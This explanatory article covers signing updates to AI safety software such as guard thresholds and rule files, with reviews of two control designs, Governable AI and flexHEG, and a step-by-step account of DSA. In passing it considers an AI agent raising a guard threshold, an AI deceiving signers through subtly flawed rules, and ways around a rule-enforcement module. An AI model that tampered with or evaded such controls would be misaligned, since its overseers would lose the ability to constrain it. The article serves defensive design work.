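# Digital signatures for controlling updates to AI safety software, and the Digital Signature Algorithm

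## What a digital signature settles about a software update

A digital signature is a short piece of data, sent with a file, that lets anyone check that the file came from the holder of a particular secret key and that nobody has altered it since. Software makers sign their updates so that a device can refuse code from anyone else. The same technique can control changes to AI safety software, the parts of a deployed AI system that constrain it. These are input and output filters, monitors, rule files, thresholds, guard models (models that judge whether a request or a reply is acceptable) and the code that enforces them.

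The Digital Signature Algorithm (DSA), a US standard from 1994, is one method of making signatures. *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), the current standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, no longer approves DSA for making new signatures, only for checking old ones.

### AI safety software and the people who might change it

In *PLLuM* (2025), a program called Guard checks every request to the Polish language models and every reply from them, with separate filters for each. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a more layered defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model past its restrictions. Classifiers that need more compute examine only the content flagged by a check that needs less, and probes read the model's internal activations. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) argues that a single guard is a single point of failure, so it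 offers guard models in several sizes. The smallest screens every request, larger ones take the doubtful cases, and people review what remains uncertain.

AI safety software is stored as ordinary files, and a very small edit can disable it. Suppose a company runs a chat model on 1,000 servers. On each server, a guard model scores requests and replies from 0 (harmless) to 1 (dangerous), a threshold file holds the score at which the system blocks them, say 0.7, and a rule file lists the forbidden subjects. The company wants only its safety team to be able to change any of these. If somebody edits one character in the threshold file, changing 0.7 to 1.7, the guard model still produces the same scores, but none can reach the threshold. The system then blocks nothing, however well the company tested the guard model. Control over who may edit the files therefore matters as much as the quality of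 their contents.

Four kinds of party might make such an edit without permission. The first is an outsider, who could break into a server or the network that carries updates and plant a new threshold file.

An insider already has access, as two cases in 2025 at xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, show. Both involved Grok's system prompt, a text of standing instructions that works much like a rule file. In February an employee told Grok to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Fortune (2025) quoted xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin as saying the employee had acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". In May, Grok began to bring up theories of "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification" and admitted that the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering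 for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025). The company promised extra checks on employees and, as VentureBeat reported, began publishing Grok's prompts so that outsiders could inspect each change. An insider can skip a review process, but if the server requires a signature, the check happens at the point where the file takes effect.

Few companies write all their own safety software. PLLuM's developers built Guard on an open-source framework whose hub offers hundreds of ready-made checks, and HaloGuard starts from the Qwen3.5 base models. Suppliers usually aren't attackers, but their new versions can remove something a customer depended on. *RFC 9124*, a document on firmware updates from the internet standards body IETF, gives the example of a manufacturer that removes a feature the device's owner had been using to keep a system safe, whether or not the manufacturer intended that use.

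The last party is an AI agent, a model that carries out tasks by running commands, with access to the servers. An agent could do damage without being hostile. For example, if asked to reduce the number of harmless requests that the guard blocks, it could raise the threshold. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026), who runs Microsoft, argues that companies should treat models as they would any capable insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control. He wants the controls on a model to be outside it, and cites a security principle from the 1970s that a program must not be able to tamper with the mechanism that enforces its permissions. A signature check fits that principle, provided the agent can neither use the signing key nor edit the checking code.

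### Hashes, keys and three functions

Signing usually begins with a hash, a short fixed-length fingerprint of a file. The common hash function SHA-256 produces 256 bits whether the input is a three-character threshold or a guard model of many gigabytes. Signatures depend on the fact that nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash. An insider who could find such a pair, one a harmless rule file and the other a harmful one, could have the safety team sign the harmless file and then ship the harmful one with the same signature.

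The signer also needs a key pair. The private key is a secret number that makes signatures, and the public key is a matching published number that checks them. A signature scheme consists of three functions:

- KeyGen(λ) → (sk, pk) picks a random private key sk and computes the public key pk. The number λ sets the level of security: a larger λ means longer keys and more work for an attacker.
- Sign(sk, m) → s takes the private key and a message m, here the update, and produces a signature s.
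- Verify(pk, m, s) → accept or reject takes the public key, the message and the signature.

For every message, Verify(pk, m, Sign(sk, m)) must give "accept". DSA is one way of filling in the three functions.

In the example, the safety team runs KeyGen once, keeps sk and copies pk to the 1,000 servers. To change the threshold, the team signs the new file and sends it out with the signature. Each server hashes the file it received, runs Verify and installs the file only on "accept". If someone alters a digit on the way, the hash changes and the check fails, so the company can send updates over networks it does not trust. A failed check does not show the cause, since a damaged download fails in the same way as an attack. NIST warns against inferring from a failed check whether the data is correct.

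Cryptographers took longer to define what makes a signature scheme secure than to come up with the idea of signing. Goldwasser, Micali and Rivest (1988), in *A Digital Signature Scheme Secure Against Adaptive Chosen-Message Attacks*, complained that cryptographers called schemes "secure" without stating against what kind of attack. One scheme they discuss, by Michael Rabin, shows why the kind of attack matters. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes, and the signature on m is a square root of m modulo n. For an attacker who only sees signatures, forging one for a chosen message is provably as hard as factoring n. But an attacker who can request signatures can pick a random x, request a signature on x² mod n and receive some square root y. Half the time y is neither x nor −x modulo n, and then the greatest common divisor of x + y and n is one of the secret primes. The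 attacker can then compute the other prime and sign any message.

The standard requirement, unforgeability under chosen-message attack, therefore gives the attacker a great deal of help. It takes the form of a game:

1. Run KeyGen and hand the attacker pk.
2. The attacker requests signatures on any messages, choosing each one after seeing the earlier replies. Call the set of these messages Q.
3. The attacker outputs a message m′ and a signature s′, and wins if Verify(pk, m′, s′) = accept and m′ is not in Q.

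A scheme is unforgeable if every attacker with feasible computing time (polynomial in λ) wins with only negligible probability, meaning a probability that eventually shrinks below 1/p(λ) for every positive polynomial p. The attacker wins even if the forged message is gibberish, so an unforgeable scheme also rules out a forged threshold file.

Step 2 is generous, but realistic. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the signer to a notary who must sign more or less whatever people bring in. The safety team is in a similar position, because it signs many of the changes that colleagues and suppliers propose. The condition in step 3 matters just as much, because it means that a signature the real signer produced on request is not a forgery, however the requester obtained it. An insider who talks the team into signing "1.7", or an agent that finds a way to submit files to the team's signing service,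 has not broken the scheme.

### Why a shared secret is not enough

A message authentication code (MAC) also protects a file against alteration, and it takes less computation than a signature. The sender and receiver share one secret key, K. The sender computes a tag, t = MAC(K, m), for the file m, and the receiver recomputes the tag and compares the two. The IETF accepts either a MAC or a signature as proof that an update is authentic.

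But with a MAC, anyone who can check a tag can also make one, and all 1,000 servers would need K to check updates. An attacker who captured a single server could read K from it, compute a valid tag for a threshold of 1.7, and send the file to the other 999, which would accept it. If the company had used signatures, the captured server would have held only pk, which is public. The attacker would still control that machine, and could probably switch off its checks, but could not authorise an update for any other.

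The company could limit the damage by giving each server its own secret, but it would then have to protect 1,000 secrets and compute 1,000 tags for each update. An auditor also couldn't tell from a tag whether the safety team or the server had made it, since both hold the secret. A signature can serve as evidence to a third party because only someone with the private key could have produced it. NIST calls this property non-repudiation. The signature identifies the key but not the person who used it, so a thief's signatures look the same as the owner's.

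### How a server knows whose key it holds

An attacker who can replace the public key on a server doesn't need to forge a signature, because the server will then accept signatures made with the attacker's own private key. The public key doesn't have to be secret, but protecting it from tampering matters as much as keeping the private key secret. NIST points out that anyone can generate a valid key pair, sign a message and claim to be the President of the United States.

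A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular person or organisation. A certification authority, which the verifier already trusts, signs it after confirming the owner's identity. The verifier needs the authority's public key to check the certificate, and it must get that key from a trusted source too. This chain has to end at a root of trust, which is a public key and checking code that the verifier trusts without further proof, usually fixed in hardware or read-only memory.

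No calculation can prove that a stored root key or certificate is trustworthy. Cooper, Feldman and Witte (2018), in *Protecting Software Integrity Through Code Signing*, call this root a trust anchor and say that its trustworthiness depends on how people install, store and manage it. The company in the example might write a root public key into each server when it builds the machine, and use the matching private key only to sign a certificate for the safety team's everyday key. When the team changes its everyday key, the company issues a new certificate and does not need to change the root key on any of the 1,000 servers.

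### Authentic, authorised, correct

A valid signature establishes only that an update is authentic, meaning that it came from the holder of the key and nobody has altered it. An update is authorised if the key holder was entitled to approve this change on this machine, and correct if it makes the system safer, or at least does what its authors intended. The signature establishes neither of these, though people often use the word "trusted" for all three.

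Suppose the company's research group has its own signing key, with a valid certificate, and signs a threshold of 0.95 for six test machines it uses to study jailbreaks. Somebody copies the file and its signature to the production servers. If the servers accept any key with a company certificate, they install the file because it is authentic, and the guard lets through a lot that it used to block. The IETF describes the same problem with firmware, where an attacker takes an update that one network's operator has approved and sends it to devices on a network whose operator has not approved it.

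The remedy is a tamper-protected policy on the server that lists which keys may change which files. In *IoT Firmware Update Architecture* (Moran, 2021), a signature or MAC shows whether firmware is corrupted, while trust anchors and authorisation policies on the device determine whether to trust its author. The policy can require more than one approval. In Moran's example, a device in critical infrastructure rejects firmware unless both its author and the device's operator have signed it. The company could likewise require both the supplier and the safety team to sign every new guard model, or require signatures from at least k of n named people.

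Policy also has to govern what happens before anyone signs. Cooper and colleagues make the signer responsible for checking who submitted the code and whether that person has the authority to request a signature. If a signing service signs whatever arrives, anyone who can reach the service has permission to update the servers. Similarly, if each engineer at xAI had held a key that was valid for prompt changes, the employee's edit in the February incident would have passed verification, and signing would have added only a record of whose key approved it. A server that also required a reviewer's key would have rejected the edit.

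A signature check cannot show that an update works correctly. The safety team may sign a new guard model in good faith and later find that it misses attacks the old one caught. Only testing can show which model is better, and improving one measure can worsen another. *Constitutional Classifiers++* weighs robustness to jailbreaks against the number of harmless requests blocked and the amount of computation needed. A company can require an update to pass such tests before it is signed, but the signature is then evidence of testing only to the extent that the team follows that rule.

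Moran calls an update "essentially authorized remote code execution", since anyone allowed to update a device can run code on it. Checking an update's source and refusing old versions stops many attacks, but the IETF says little defence remains once the trusted party is compromised. The company's trusted party is its safety team. An attacker who gets the team's signature on one threshold file containing "1.7" switches off the guard on all 1,000 servers without failing any signature check.

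## Two published designs for signed AI safety rules

To control changes with signatures, a company must first decide which files need a signature and whom to keep out. Two published designs differ on these questions. *Governable AI* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to protect machinery, such as a car, from the AI that operates it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes a way to hold the owners of AI chips to agreed rules, even if the owner is a government with the equipment to take chips apart.

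### A rule checker between the AI and the machine

In Governable AI, the AI sends each command to a small program called the rule enforcement module. The module runs on a separate computer and is the only program with access to the motors and brakes. It compares the command with a set of rules, then passes it on, replaces it with a permitted command or drops it. One example rule sets a maximum steering angle that depends on the car's speed. If the AI commands a sharper turn, the module steers to the maximum instead.

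Wang and colleagues keep the rules separate from the module's code and sign each with a different key. Transport specialists can therefore write a new rule, and a government agency can approve it, without anyone changing the code. Rules may contain only deterministic logic without recursion, such as comparisons and decision trees, so that engineers can test the module exhaustively or prove by computer that it works.

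This restriction limits the design's usefulness for AI safety software. Such a rule can express the chat company's threshold of 0.7 but not the question of whether a reply helps someone build a weapon, so the company needs a guard model. The company could sign the guard model's file and let an enforcement module apply the threshold. The guarantee would then cover only the comparison of the guard model's score with 0.7, not the score itself.

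The design rests on three assumptions:

- The AI and the critical system run on physically separate devices.
- The AI attacks only through software and networks. It cannot, for instance, use a robot to solder its own wires to the brakes.
- People can write rules that, if fully enforced, keep the critical system from threatening society. The rules only have to cover current and near-future risks, because people can update them.

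Within these limits, Wang and colleagues assume that the AI wants a catastrophe and has "infinite intelligence", meaning that it knows every detail of the system's design and source code, can find every vulnerability and can work out the best attack.

### Signing and loading a rule

An AI like that could probably take over any reachable computer with an exploitable flaw, so the signing happens on offline computers. One terminal signs rules, another signs the enforcement module, and both stay switched off when not in use. The signer personally keeps a USB device that contains the private key. A chip in the device generates the key and signs with it, but never releases it.

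A new set of rules goes through ten steps:

1. The signer plugs the USB device into the terminal.
2. The signer starts the signing program and asks it to sign the rules.
3. The program computes the hash of the rules.
4. The program sends the hash to the chip in the USB device.
5. The chip signs the hash with the private key.
6. The program collects the signature from the chip.
7. Somebody copies the rules and the signature to the enforcement module, over any channel.
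8. The module computes the hash of the rules it received.
9. The module applies the public key to the signature.
10. If the result matches the hash from step 8, the module loads the rules.

The chip receives only a hash in step 4, so it cannot check which rules it is signing. If an attacker had replaced the signing program, the signer could see harmless rules on the screen while the chip signed the hash of harmful ones. To guard against this, the terminal checks its own software each time it starts. Wang and colleagues also allow a version that requires signatures from any M of N authorised people, and suggest that a parliament could use it to approve rules by majority.

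Wang and colleagues include deception among the AI's possible strategies, but none of the nine attack paths they analyse involves the AI deceiving a signer. An AI could do this, for instance, by helping to draft a long set of traffic rules and leaving a subtle gap in it.

### What the proof and the experiments show

Wang and colleagues offer a formal proof that every command reaching the machinery is acceptable. Leaving out the parallel argument for the module's own code, it runs as follows:

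1. A set of good rules, qr, exists. When the module applies qr, it turns any command in any situation into an acceptable one.
2. Verification undoes signing: verify(sign(x, prv), pub) = x exactly when the private key prv and the public key pub belong together.
3. Two files have the same hash only if they are identical.
4. The module loads a set of rules r only if verify(sign(hash(qr), prv), pub) = hash(r).
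5. With matching keys, line 2 makes the left side of that equation equal to hash(qr). So hash(qr) = hash(r), and by line 3, r = qr. The module is using the good rules, and its commands are acceptable.

Line 2 describes the simplest form of RSA, a widely used scheme based on factoring, in which the verifier recovers the hash from the signature. It does not describe DSA or its elliptic-curve version, ECDSA, in which the verifier gets only "accept" or "reject". Wang and colleagues nevertheless list ECDSA as a suitable algorithm. Rewriting the proof around a yes-or-no check could fix this mismatch.

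A more serious gap is that the proof does not rule out forgery. For example, a scheme could use the same number as both the public and private key, add it to the hash to sign, and subtract it to verify. Verification would undo signing exactly when the keys match, as line 2 requires, yet anyone who knew the public key could sign anything. The proof avoids this problem only because line 4 assumes that the signature came from signing the good rules. A real attacker can submit any string of bits, as in the unforgeability game. Wang and colleagues mention that standard algorithms are unforgeable, but their proof does not use this. If it did, it would show that the module almost certainly runs whatever rules the signers approved, though it would still have to assume that those rules are good.

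Their main experiment tested the enforcement module on route planning. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, had to find a path across a grid in which some squares were impassable. Whenever the model proposed a move onto an impassable square, the module rejected the move, reported the violation and let the model try again. The researchers tested ten random maps of each size, ten times each. Without the module, the model succeeded 90% of the time on 3×3 grids, 70% on 5×5 and 10% on 7×7. With the module, it succeeded every time. The result shows that a rule check with retries helps a model that makes mistakes, but the experiment did not test the module against a model trying to defeat it.

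The researchers also tested deliberate interference. Linux blocked the module's program file from running after they altered it, and blocked access to the rule file after they altered that too. It also stopped a process named "malicious_ai" from opening the port that controls the machinery. These tests confirm that standard Linux security features work when set up correctly, but no skilled attacker tried to get past them. The published code for the port check recognises the port by its file name, so a program with administrator rights on that computer could probably get around the check by giving the port a second name. Signed rules would not help, because the attacker's commands would never pass through the module.

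### Could an infinitely intelligent AI forge a signature?

Wang and colleagues chose cryptography because they believe that greater intelligence does not help an attacker break it. They argue that if the underlying mathematical problems are hard and nobody leaks a key, even an infinitely intelligent AI could only try every possible key. They calculate that this would take about 6 × 10^47 years for a 256-bit key if each of the world's 8 billion people contributed a 128-core, 3 GHz processor and each core tested one key per clock cycle.

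That estimate is reasonable for a good secret-key cipher, but a signature scheme also has a public key, which an attacker can use in calculations. Wang and colleagues name factoring and the discrete logarithm problem among the hard problems they rely on, and known methods solve both far faster than trying every key would.

The discrete logarithm problem is to find x given g, p and y = g^x mod p. Suppose x is less than a million. Trying every value could take a million steps, but an attacker can find x in at most about 2,000. Any such x can be written as 1,000i + j, where i and j are both less than 1,000. The attacker first computes g^j mod p for all 1,000 values of j and stores the results in a table, then starts from y and repeatedly divides by g^1000 (mod p). After i divisions, the result is g^j, which is in the table, so the attacker learns both i and j.

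The method needs about 2√N steps for N possible values, and related methods do about as well without the enormous table. A 256-bit x therefore takes roughly 2^128 steps instead of 2^256. At one step per clock cycle, the computers in Wang and colleagues' example would need about 3.5 billion years, which is still impractical but more than 10^38 times faster than their estimate.

Factoring algorithms beat exhaustive search by an even wider margin. An ordinary laptop can factor a 256-bit RSA modulus within minutes, so RSA keys have to be much longer. NIST rates a 3,072-bit RSA key, one of the options that Wang and colleagues list, as roughly equal in strength to a 128-bit secret key. A large quantum computer could efficiently solve both the factoring and discrete logarithm problems, and none of the signature algorithms they list would withstand one.

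Well-chosen signatures are still secure against every published attack that runs on ordinary computers. But Wang and colleagues' claim depends mostly on the condition that the problems really are hard, and no one has proved that factoring or discrete logarithms are. The main evidence is that mathematicians have looked for fast methods for decades without finding one. This is good evidence about human attackers, but weaker evidence about an attacker assumed to be infinitely intelligent, because finding a better algorithm takes intelligence, and AI models have already found new attacks on some schemes. If infinite intelligence included unlimited computation, signatures would offer no protection. Wang and colleagues assume that each public key has only one matching private key, so the attacker could test candidates until one fitted.

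Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, addresses the same worry by not relying on a single algorithm. The design puts thousands of small circuits on an AI chip. Each circuit sends out a fresh random number and does its part of the chip's work only if it has recently received a licence that an authority signed for that number. The main version checks ECDSA signatures. Petrie recommends adding circuits that use other algorithms, including quantum-resistant ones, and ideally some that use no cryptography.

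One circuit of this last kind stores 10,000 secret random bits, and the authority keeps a copy. Each monthly licence must contain 50 of the bits, which the circuit picks at random. Even after 100 licences, an attacker who had recorded them all would know at most half of the bits. They would have to guess about 25 of the next 50, which would take about 2^25 guesses, or roughly a year at one guess per second. Being clever does not help anyone guess a random bit, so Wang and colleagues' argument does apply here. The drawback, as with any shared secret, is that anyone who can read the bits out of the chip can make licences for that circuit.

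### Rules that several governments must sign

Wang and colleagues assume that nobody attacks the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) drop this assumption in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, which describes a design called flexHEG. The basic idea came from David Dalrymple. A tamper-proof enclosure holds an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor, which inspects the instructions and data going in and out. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the system erases its secret keys and can also permanently disable the AI chip.

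The guarantee processor can enforce rules. For example, it could require particular safety features in any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, or allow a model to run only with its safeguards in place. But it can check only the computation, not the user's intent. If a user searches a program for security flaws, the processor cannot distinguish an attempt to repair them from an attempt to exploit them.

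Rival governments would not accept a system in which one of them could change the rules alone. Petrie and Aarne therefore propose that the processor should accept an update only if at least k of n named parties have signed it. Their check works like this:

1. Compute the SHA-256 hash of the new firmware, which is the software that runs on the guarantee processor.
2. Take the next signature, along with the name of its supposed signer.
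3. Skip it if the name is not on the stored list of authorised signers, or if that signer already counts towards the total.
4. Look up the signer's public key and verify the signature. If it is valid, add one to the total.
5. Accept the update as soon as the total reaches k. If the signatures run out first, reject it.

Step 3 stops one party from submitting its own signature k times. The check compares names, so whoever sets up the list must make sure no party is on it twice under different names.

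The number of signatures required can depend on the type of update. The chat company might require four of the five people on its safety team to sign a new guard model, but only two to sign a new threshold between 0.6 and 0.8. A threshold outside that range, such as 1.7, would need four signatures.

An update can also change who approves later updates and how many of them must agree. This lets the parties admit a new member or replace a stolen key, but it could also let some parties exclude others. If any three of five governments can approve an update, three of them could sign one that removes the other two from the list of approvers, leaving those two with no say afterwards. The designers could build in permanent limits on future updates, but Petrie and Aarne note that security flaws in a part that nobody can revoke may be impossible to patch without the users' cooperation.

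Expressing the right limits in code is also hard. In the companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) give the example of a ban on future rules that disadvantage particular states. They do not know how to define such rules precisely enough for a chip to check. A ratchet, which lets rules become more permissive but never stricter, would be easier to build. It would suit an agreement that began by banning nearly all large computations and then allowed the ones that turned out to be safe.

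### Expiry dates, vetoes and hostages

Aarne and Petrie suggest a basic configuration for an international treaty. Every approver, probably a major state or bloc of states, must sign each change to the rules. Each update expires after a fixed time, such as three months, and a device locks itself if it has not received a new one by then. A majority of approvers can extend the life of the current update.

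Aarne and Petrie prefer unanimity because a voting system would let some states combine against others. A coalition with enough votes could approve rules that slow down a type of chip used mainly by one rival. To block such rules alone, a state would need n − k + 1 votes (the report gives n − k, which is one too few). They expect major states to negotiate a veto for themselves anyway. But unanimity makes negotiations longer, and the approver most willing to take risks limits how strict the rules can be.

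Updates need an expiry date because an owner who disliked new rules could otherwise refuse to install them. Petrie and Aarne describe an alternative in which the chip needs a regularly renewed licence that states the oldest version it may run. Either way, a state can delay new rules for as long as its current licence or update lasts. A shorter period makes the rules take effect sooner but creates more work for the people who run the chips, especially if the chips have no internet connection.

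Combining expiry with unanimity can lead to deadlock. If A, B and C must all sign, and they have not agreed on new rules when the old ones expire, every device in all three blocs locks. A could exploit this by threatening to withhold its signature until the others made concessions. The threat would be worse if A had secretly found a way around the guarantee processor on its own chips, because it could then shut down everyone else's chips and keep using its own. The majority extension protects B and C by letting them sign to keep the old rules running without A.

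But approvers could also use an extension to avoid stricter rules. Suppose all three approve stricter rules after learning of a new danger. B and C could then secretly sign an extension of the old rules and use it in some of their data centres, where the chips cannot detect that stricter rules exist. Requiring only one signature for an extension would let B do this alone, while requiring all three would let A again refuse to sign until the others met its demands. Even with a majority rule, two approvers could refuse to extend and make demands of the third.

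Aarne and Petrie discuss two further defences against secret extensions. The chips could report which version of the rules they are running, though a government might claim to have lost some chips in transit. Alternatively, the approvers could keep their private keys inside flexHEG devices that number everything they sign and refuse to sign two conflicting updates. Aarne and Petrie leave the details of the second defence to future research.

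Aarne and Petrie also propose a fallback called a baseline ruleset. A device whose update had expired would still allow small computations instead of locking completely. This would reduce the harm from deadlock and give a hostage-taker less power, but they expect the fallback to be very difficult to build into early versions.

It is not obvious that a treaty should use binding rules at all. The alternative is for chips only to report what they have done, so that other states can respond to a violation. Aarne and Petrie compare the two with a simple model of an AI race between two states. Let U be the value of winning the race, relative to a value of 1 for keeping the agreement. Let d be the probability that an uncontrolled race ends in catastrophe, and w the probability that the first state to break the agreement goes on to win. Losing and catastrophe both count as 0, so breaking the agreement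 does not pay if

U × (1 − d) × w < 1.

With U = 1.5 and d = 0.1, the agreement is stable as long as w is below 0.74. With U = 2, the limit drops to 0.56, so the result depends heavily on how much states want to win.

Binding rules could increase w. If one state defeats the guarantee processor on all its chips, its rivals' chips remain bound by the rules, and the state can veto any update that would release them. Under a reporting agreement, the rivals could respond as soon as they noticed. Aarne and Petrie conclude that a reporting agreement would probably be more stable, provided that it was enough to deal with the risks. They see a stronger case for binding rules if even a short violation could do catastrophic damage or give one state a decisive advantage.

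### How much of this exists

Neither design has a record of protecting an AI system in real use. Wang and colleagues list deploying their design as future work, along with extending it from one machine to many, which the chat company would need for its 1,000 servers. They have not shown that people can write adequate rules for a complicated system, or that the safeguards can withstand a capable attacker.

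FlexHEG is further from completion because it needs new hardware. According to *Can Hardware Save Us from Software?*, projects received about $4 million in November 2024 and developers demonstrated an early prototype that month, but the technology was not ready for deployment. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, which is only a small part of what a guarantee processor would have to do. They estimate that an outside team would need $10–100 million to develop a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy processor, a reliable record of each chip's computations and software to check that record against the rules. If all this proved easy to add to existing hardware, deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers had to build it into new chips, they estimate that 3.7 to 7.9 years would pass before those chips replaced older ones in frontier AI development.

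A year after the flexHEG reports, Ansari's *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) assessed 20 ways to govern AI through hardware. Ansari placed flexHEG in the second-lowest of four categories, for ideas that are technically plausible but lack working prototypes. The lowest category, "speculative", included requiring several parties to sign before a large training run could start, partly because nobody had worked out how to manage the keys or what to do if a signatory failed to respond. Ansari also pointed out that the guarantee processor is a single point of failure and that no published work shows how much it would slow the AI chip.

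Petrie's thousands of separate circuits avoid that single point of failure, since an attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Even 10,000 of them would take up less than 1% of an Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. However, they control only whether the chip may run, and cannot enforce detailed rules on what it does. The authority's public keys are also part of the wiring, so nobody could replace them if someone stole the private keys. Petrie suggests requiring several parties to cooperate to use the private keys, and using different keys for different batches of chips.

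Other proposals treat flexHEG as a long-term project. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recommends working on simpler licensing schemes at the same time. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that older chips would stay in use for years with few or no guarantees, and presents flexHEG as one layer of protection among several. Simpler chips that need authorisation to run already exist in some form, as Axios reported in *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (September 2026). But the Center for a New American Security, a think tank that proposed such a scheme for AI chips in 2024, says existing versions would need strengthening against sophisticated attacks.

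The chat company could use parts of both designs without waiting for new chips. Offline signing, joint approval and expiry dates all work with ordinary software, and the company already controls the building where its servers are. It would have to decide what a server does when its threshold file expires and nobody has signed a new one. If the server stops answering, any team member whose signature is essential can shut down the service by refusing to sign, but if it keeps answering without the guard, an attacker has a reason to delay the update.

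## The Digital Signature Algorithm step by step

Petrie's off-switch design checks licences with ECDSA, a variant of DSA that uses the same equations. DSA is easier to work through by hand because it needs only arithmetic with remainders. NIST now approves DSA only for checking old signatures.

### How DSA became a standard

In 1982 the US government asked for proposals for a public-key signature standard. In August 1991 NIST proposed DSA, which adapted earlier schemes by the cryptographers Taher ElGamal and Claus Schnorr.

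Many software companies had already built products on RSA and objected to a different federal standard. The National Security Agency (NSA), which both makes and breaks codes, had designed the Digital Signature Algorithm. NIST's *Announcing Issuance of Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 186-5, Digital Signature Standard* (2023) states this, but in 1993 it took a freedom-of-information request to confirm the NSA's role.

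DSA was also the subject of a patent dispute. The government held a patent on it, in the name of former NSA employee David Kravitz, and let anyone use it for free. Schnorr claimed that his own patent also covered DSA. NIST wrote in the 1994 standard that the Department of Commerce knew of no patents that DSA would infringe. Both patents have since expired.

The Secretary of Commerce approved DSA in May 1994 as Federal Information Processing Standard (FIPS) 186, which took effect that December. DSA was the only algorithm in the standard until NIST added RSA in 1998 and ECDSA in 2000.

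### Parameters and keys

DSA starts from three public numbers, which many signers can share:

- p is a large prime.
- q is a smaller prime that divides p − 1.
- g is a number between 1 and p whose powers, modulo p, repeat after exactly q steps.

To find g, take any h between 1 and p − 1 and compute g = h^((p−1)/q) mod p. If the result is 1, try another h. By Fermat's little theorem, h^(p−1) mod p = 1, so g^q mod p = 1 too. Adding q to an exponent of g therefore doesn't change the result mod p, just as adding 12 hours leaves the hands of a clock in the same position. The rest of the algorithm depends on this property.

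To make a key pair, the signer picks a random private key x from 1 to q − 1 and computes the public key y = g^x mod p. A computer can find y quickly by repeatedly squaring g and multiplying the required powers together, which takes about 380 multiplications for a 256-bit x. Finding x from y is the discrete logarithm problem.

The 1994 standard allowed a p of 512 to 1,024 bits and fixed q at 160 bits. NIST increased the sizes in 2009, and the 2013 version of the standard lists four approved pairs of sizes for p and q. The last column of this table shows roughly how many steps an attacker would need to find x with the square-root method, a number that depends only on q.

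| Bits in p | Bits in q | Decimal digits in p | Bits in a signature | Steps to find x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 160 | about 309 | 320 | 2^80 |
| 2,048 | 224 | 617 | 448 | 2^112 |
| 2,048 | 256 | 617 | 512 | 2^128 |
| 3,072 | 256 | 925 | 512 | 2^128 |

NIST requires a certification authority to use a pair at least as large as those of the signers it certifies. Otherwise the authority's key could be the easiest one to break, and whoever broke it could certify any key.

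People who share a p also have to trust whoever chose it. Some rare primes have a hidden structure that makes discrete logarithms easier for anyone who knows about it. The 1994 standard therefore includes a recipe for generating p and q from a hash:

1. Choose an arbitrary seed of at least 160 bits.
2. Hash the seed to get a candidate for q, and start again with a new seed if the candidate is not prime.
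3. Hash further numbers derived from the seed to get a number X as long as p should be.
4. Move X to a nearby number that leaves remainder 1 when divided by 2q, and test whether that number is prime. If it is, use it as p.
5. Otherwise return to step 3 with new hashes. After 4,096 failures, start again with a new seed.

If whoever ran the recipe publishes the seed and the number of attempts, anyone can repeat the calculation. Someone trying to cheat could try many seeds, but would be very unlikely to find a prime with the hidden structure they need.

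### Signing and verifying

To sign an update, the signer goes through these steps:

1. Hash the update. If the hash is longer than q, keep only as many of its leftmost bits as q has. Call the result H.
2. Pick a fresh secret number k, the nonce, at random from 1 to q − 1.
3. Compute r = (g^k mod p) mod q.
4. Compute s = k⁻¹(H + xr) mod q, where k⁻¹ is the number that gives 1 when multiplied by k modulo q.
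5. If r or s is 0, go back to step 2. Otherwise the signature is the pair (r, s).

Step 5 guards against two rare cases. If s were 0, then H + xr would be a multiple of q, and anyone could solve for x. If r were 0, x would drop out of the formula for s, so the signature would not depend on the private key. The 1994 standard made this check optional, but the 2013 version requires it.

A server that receives the update and its signature does the following:

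1. Reject the signature unless r and s are both between 1 and q − 1. Software that skips this check can accept forgeries.
2. Hash the received file and shorten the hash in the same way to get H.
3. Compute w = s⁻¹ mod q.
4. Compute u1 = Hw mod q and u2 = rw mod q.
5. Compute v = (g^u1 · y^u2 mod p) mod q.
6. Accept if v = r.

A genuine signature always passes, for the following reason. Multiplying both sides of the signing equation by k and by w gives

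k = w(H + xr) = Hw + x(rw) = u1 + x·u2 (mod q).

Since y = g^x, and exponents of g matter only modulo q,

g^u1 · y^u2 = g^(u1 + x·u2) = g^k (mod p).

Reducing both ends modulo q gives v on the left and r on the right. The server reconstructs g^k without learning k or x.

### An example with small numbers

Take p = 23 and q = 11, which divides 22. With h = 2, the formula gives g = 2² = 4. These are the powers of 4 modulo 23:

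| n | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4^n mod 23 | 4 | 16 | 18 | 3 | 12 | 2 | 8 | 9 | 13 | 6 | 1 |

The chat company's safety team picks x = 7 as its private key, so its public key is y = 8. The team wants to lower the guard's threshold from 0.7 to 0.65, and the new threshold file has the hash value H = 2. The team picks k = 3 and computes:

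- r = (4³ mod 23) mod 11 = 18 mod 11 = 7
- k⁻¹ = 4, because 3 × 4 = 12, which leaves remainder 1 when divided by 11
- s = 4 × (2 + 7 × 7) mod 11 = 204 mod 11 = 6

The signature is (7, 6). Each server then computes:

- w = 2, because 6 × 2 = 12
- u1 = 2 × 2 = 4 and u2 = 7 × 2 mod 11 = 3
- v = (4⁴ × 8³ mod 23) mod 11 = (3 × 6 mod 23) mod 11 = 18 mod 11 = 7

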